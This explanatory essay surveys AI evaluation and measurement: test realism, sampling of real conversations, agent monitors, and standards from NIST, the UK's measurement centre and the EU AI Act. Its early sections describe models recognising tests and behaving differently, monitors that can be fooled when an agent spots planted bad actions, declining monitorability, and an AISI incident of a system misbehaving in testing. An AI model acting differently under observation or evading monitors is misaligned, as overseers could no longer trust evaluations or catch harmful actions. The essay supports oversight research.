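One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI advises software developers to give their test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can show a model that it is being tested. A laboratory could also replay real tasks from the past, although a replay stops being realistic once the model does something the original worker did not. Greater realism may also stop working once the next model notices smaller clues.

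To address this in cars, the European Union added road tests to its approval procedure in 2017. The equivalent for an AI assistant is to review a random sample of its real conversations. If the reviewers choose the sample afterwards, nothing in a conversation can reveal whether they will read it. If the true failure rate were 2%, they would find about 40 failures in 2,000 conversations and could estimate the rate with a standard uncertainty of about 0.3 percentage points. Reviewers at different companies need to agree on what counts as a failure, and shared reference cases would help them do so.

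This kind of sampling needs users' permission or some protection of their privacy, and it is useless for very rare failures. It also finds harm only after it has happened. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a model to a few users first, if those users resemble later ones.

Developers also use monitors to catch harmful actions by AI agents in time. A monitor is typically another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning as it works. OpenAI monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them, and it has other AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Testers can estimate a monitor's error rate by planting bad actions, much as engineers test inspectors with cracked parts. But an agent that recognises the planted situation may not act as it would at work, so the estimate, like the original test, may not predict what happens in use.

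Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of AI systems that let a monitor catch bad behaviour. They found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI, where they did the work, had an incident in which an AI system did not behave as intended during testing.

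## What AI measurement bodies and rules now require

Public bodies have responded to these problems mainly with documentary standards, most of which are voluntary and several of which are still drafts. Only a few projects aim to produce references that laboratories could check their results against. AI has no accepted counterpart to aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, and the companies that build the most advanced models use a different kind of threshold.

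### Guidance for outside evaluators

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had organised the joint tests, dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a stronger focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator, and calls public trust vital to AI adoption. The network published its first guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built, and covers tests of a model's abilities that a program or another AI model grades.

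Under the guide, an evaluator first decides what the test is for, then defines exactly what it should measure and what it leaves out, and only then looks for a benchmark. Wallach and colleagues recommend much the same order. But the evaluator may choose any explicit definition, so two laboratories can follow the guide and still test different things under the name of "reasoning".

According to the guide, evaluators comparing models should score them all in the same way but should not always use the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in this way, and an evaluator could justify either under the guide, depending on the purpose of the test.

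An evaluator who adapts the prompt by trying fifty versions on the same questions and reporting the best result will overstate the model's ability. The guide therefore tells evaluators to tune the prompt on one set of questions and take the final score from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the score. This split makes the score fairer but less precise. A score of 82% on 200 questions has a standard uncertainty of 2.7 percentage points, but if only 50 of those questions are used for the score, the uncertainty is 5.4 points. Large benchmarks need a smaller share of questions for tuning.

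Some of the advice resembles calibration, such as comparing an AI grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. The advice also includes keeping full logs that record the model version, the company that ran the model, the code and all the settings. In metrology, this kind of documentation supports a traceable result, but AI evaluation has no agreed reference to trace results back to.

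The closest thing to a reference is the developer's own published score. A company that runs someone else's model may use a compressed or faulty copy, so evaluators should check a small exploratory set of questions against the developer's results. The guide suggests using two to five questions. If the original model scores 90% and the copy scores only 70%, the copy will still get at least four out of five questions right 53% of the time, so the check will often miss a serious fault. The developer also has an interest in publishing a high score.

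The guide leaves out much of what matters most for safety:

- attempts to break through a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- tests of a model's tendencies, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a model helps people with a task

It also excludes the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. How often the house-selling assistant misleads buyers is a tendency, so an evaluator who wanted to measure it would have to look elsewhere for advice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will focus particularly on agents next.

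Starting with the simplest tests is reasonable if standards grow out of practice, because the institutes could write down what their members had already learned. But a regulator could not treat compliance with the guide as evidence that a model is safe, because a laboratory can follow every step and learn only how well the model answers science questions.

### NIST's drafts

The network built on NIST's draft AI 800-2, published in January 2026, which also covers automated benchmarks. The draft goes further than the network's guide by including a part on analysing and reporting results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and bases them partly on CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations. It asked readers which practices are already established and which are emerging, a question that makes sense only if practice comes before the standard.

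NIST is recommending ways to run benchmarks while still investigating whether the tests work and what their results mean. The US government's AI Action Plan assigns NIST to lead the science of AI measurement, and Keller and colleagues have published a list of open questions for that science. The first is construct validity, and another is how well tests before a model's release predict its effects afterwards.

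A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a method for designing their own assessments rather than a common test. The name combines the initials of "test, evaluation, verification and validation" with the ending of words such as "decathlon". In four stages, an organisation decides what it wants to know and assembles "events" and "tools" that produce the relevant data. An estate agency assessing its AI system might have staff pose as buyers, survey them afterwards about a property's damp cellar and search the transcripts for false statements.

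Such an assessment would tell the agency much more about its own risks than a general index would. But a rival agency would probably choose different events, and then nobody could compare the two results. Supporters of shared units instead want a common scale, which may fit each user less well. NIST might eventually combine the two approaches by keeping some events the same for everybody, as shared questions connect two versions of a test on a Rasch scale.

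The most recent draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about people as well as models. NIST opened it for comment in November 2026 and will accept comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the name that a federal order in September gave to AI. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. In a typical study, one group uses the model, a second group has only ordinary tools such as an internet search, and the researchers compare how many in each group succeed.

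An uplift study measures what people manage to do with a model's answers, so it comes closer to measuring real harm than a benchmark does. It is also slow, expensive and imprecise. Suppose 20 out of 100 people complete a laboratory task with the model, and 10 out of another 100 complete it without. The difference is 10 percentage points with a standard uncertainty of 5, so the true uplift could be almost nothing or as much as 20 points. Halving the uncertainty would take 800 people instead of 200, and the developer might well replace the model before the study ended.

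### Test data that developers cannot see

The closest thing NIST has to a measurement standard for AI is a collection of secret test data. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, some organisations contribute a dataset and a task, and others submit models. NIST runs every model on the same data and scores them all the same way. Since developers never see the data, they can't train their models on it. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the public results will include measures of uncertainty.

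The programme is still very small. It started in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model, although NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. The first three concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genetic data and events in videos, not the safety of chatbots or agents. NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks, and says that a result is not an endorsement. Participation is voluntary, so the developer of a weak model can choose not to take part.

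Because NIST keeps the data to itself, it does the measuring, like the outside laboratory in a postal audit of radiotherapy. If a developer reported 95% on its own genetic data and NIST measured 80% on a similar task, the developer would have good reason to look for the cause. For safety tests, the same arrangement would be most useful if a regulator could require developers to take part.

### Britain's Centre for AI Measurement

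The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has the most explicit commitment to metrology. It announced the Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026 and launched it on 10 November. The government is providing £10.5 million, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. NPL wants metrology to be the basis of AI assurance, the work of finding and reducing an AI system's risks before they affect anyone. In *National metrology institutes in artificial intelligence machine learning*, NPL argues for traceable and, ideally, internationally agreed methods and measures.

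NPL is not asking engineers to wait for these, though. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes three areas of work: the science of measurement, help for companies trying out new assurance methods in real conditions, and better coordination among the people involved. The first two will run at the same time. The scientific work includes ways to define what a test measures, so the centre adopts part of the argument for agreeing on concepts first. NPL also hopes the centre will bring assurance tools to market faster and give British companies an advantage.

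One talk at the launch was about moving from frameworks to measurement protocols. A detailed protocol could have prevented the gap between Singapore's and America's first results on GSM8K. But to make results traceable in the metrologist's sense, the centre would also have to produce references with known values, like the blood samples for HbA1c.

### Accuracy in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives metrology a small legal role. Under *Article 15*, AI systems that the law classes as high-risk must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article's second paragraph requires the European Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities, among others, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but only "as appropriate". The accuracy requirement applies whether or not the Commission succeeds.

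*Recital 74*, an explanatory passage in the Act, connects these benchmarks with EU law on scales and meters. Under the directive on weighing instruments, an ordinary shop scale with 5 g divisions may be wrong by at most 2.5 g at 1 kg when an inspector first approves it, and the inspector can check this with traceable weights. Article 15 sets no such limit for a system that ranks job applicants, and the provider declares the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Two providers who each tested on their own data could both declare 92%, and an employer would not know which system makes fewer mistakes.

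The Act relies on documentary standards for its details, and these are late. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the slow preparation of standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also reports a wish to have standards available before the requirements apply. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

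| Type of AI | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers have in effect applied a version of the argument that standards come first, but as a result a company can sell an applicant-ranking system for an extra 16 months without meeting the Act's accuracy requirement. The delay is easy to defend for accuracy itself, because companies can't readily prove that a system's accuracy is "appropriate" if nobody has agreed on how to measure it, and inspectors in different countries might judge the same system differently.

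The delay is harder to defend for precautions that don't depend on a measurement. Radiation workers, for example, had some protection before a unit of dose existed. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events and allow a person to intervene, and lawmakers could have kept the original dates for those duties.

The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, did not change. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, would still take on its full role on 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations of the models with the most serious risks to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

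Internal validity means that a result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test, such as answers leaking into the training data. Reproducibility means that somebody else can repeat the test and get the same result. Both demands are sensible, but the definitions don't specify how close two results have to be. External validity, which means that a result holds outside the test, is harder still to demonstrate for a model that may recognise a test. The network's guide instructs evaluators to report any suspicion the model expresses that it is being tested, but warns that a model may be suspicious without mentioning it.

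### Capability thresholds and risk limits

Developers of the most advanced models set their own rules for when a model needs stronger protection. These rules usually rely on capability thresholds, which describe something dangerous a model can do. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model in its "High" category for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Aviation and nuclear regulators instead limit how often an accident may happen.

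Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making such a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If 1,000 people try each year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If only ten people try, it rises from 0.001 to 0.003. A capability threshold would put the model in the same category in both cases, even though the added risk is a hundred times greater in the first. A limit on expected deaths would distinguish between them.

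Developers still have a good reason to use thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities before release, but nobody has reliable records of how many people would try to misuse it. A threshold lets a developer prepare for a serious danger without having to estimate how likely it is. The safety classes for medical software avoid a similar difficulty.

An AI developer whose model crosses the threshold has to add safeguards, but the threshold sets no limit on how often these may fail. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to reduce a potentially catastrophic failure to a stated rate. Whether a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests is enough depends on the number of attempts, which the threshold leaves out. The developer also usually decides what counts as "meaningful" help, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that its model falls short of the threshold.

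Outside evaluators could check the developer's judgement, but they need more than access to the model. They also have to test something relevant, record how they did it and report to someone who can act on the result. AISI summarises advice from two other members of the network. The French institute recommends starting with the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change the next step. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about methods, except for details such as dangerous test questions and successful ways around safeguards. If a developer would release its model whatever the evaluators found, the public would learn more from their access about the company's cooperation than about the model.

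### Enforcing the standards that already exist

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objects to AI companies inventing their own risk thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems established how much danger society accepts from such technology. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established methods and terms with vague ones that permit greater risks. In their view, AI models in safety-critical and military systems should have to meet the same assurance requirements as the rest of those systems.

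This position requires very little new measurement science. A company that wanted to put a language model into a reactor's protection system would have to justify a probability of failure on demand, as the designers of Sizewell B did. If it couldn't, the regulator would refuse permission, so the company rather than the public would bear the consequences of lacking a suitable measurement. For now, that would probably keep general-purpose models out of the most critical functions.

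The argument is weaker where no such regulator exists. Safety standards for aircraft and reactors assume that engineers know what a system is for, and they deal mainly with accidents. They offer little guidance on a chatbot that millions of people use at home for different purposes, including a few who want help with a crime. Khlaaf and West's demand leaves that part of the problem unsolved, but it would cover many of the uses in which a mistake could kill someone. For example, a hospital that used the same chatbot to calculate drug doses would be using it in an area that already has rules for medical devices.
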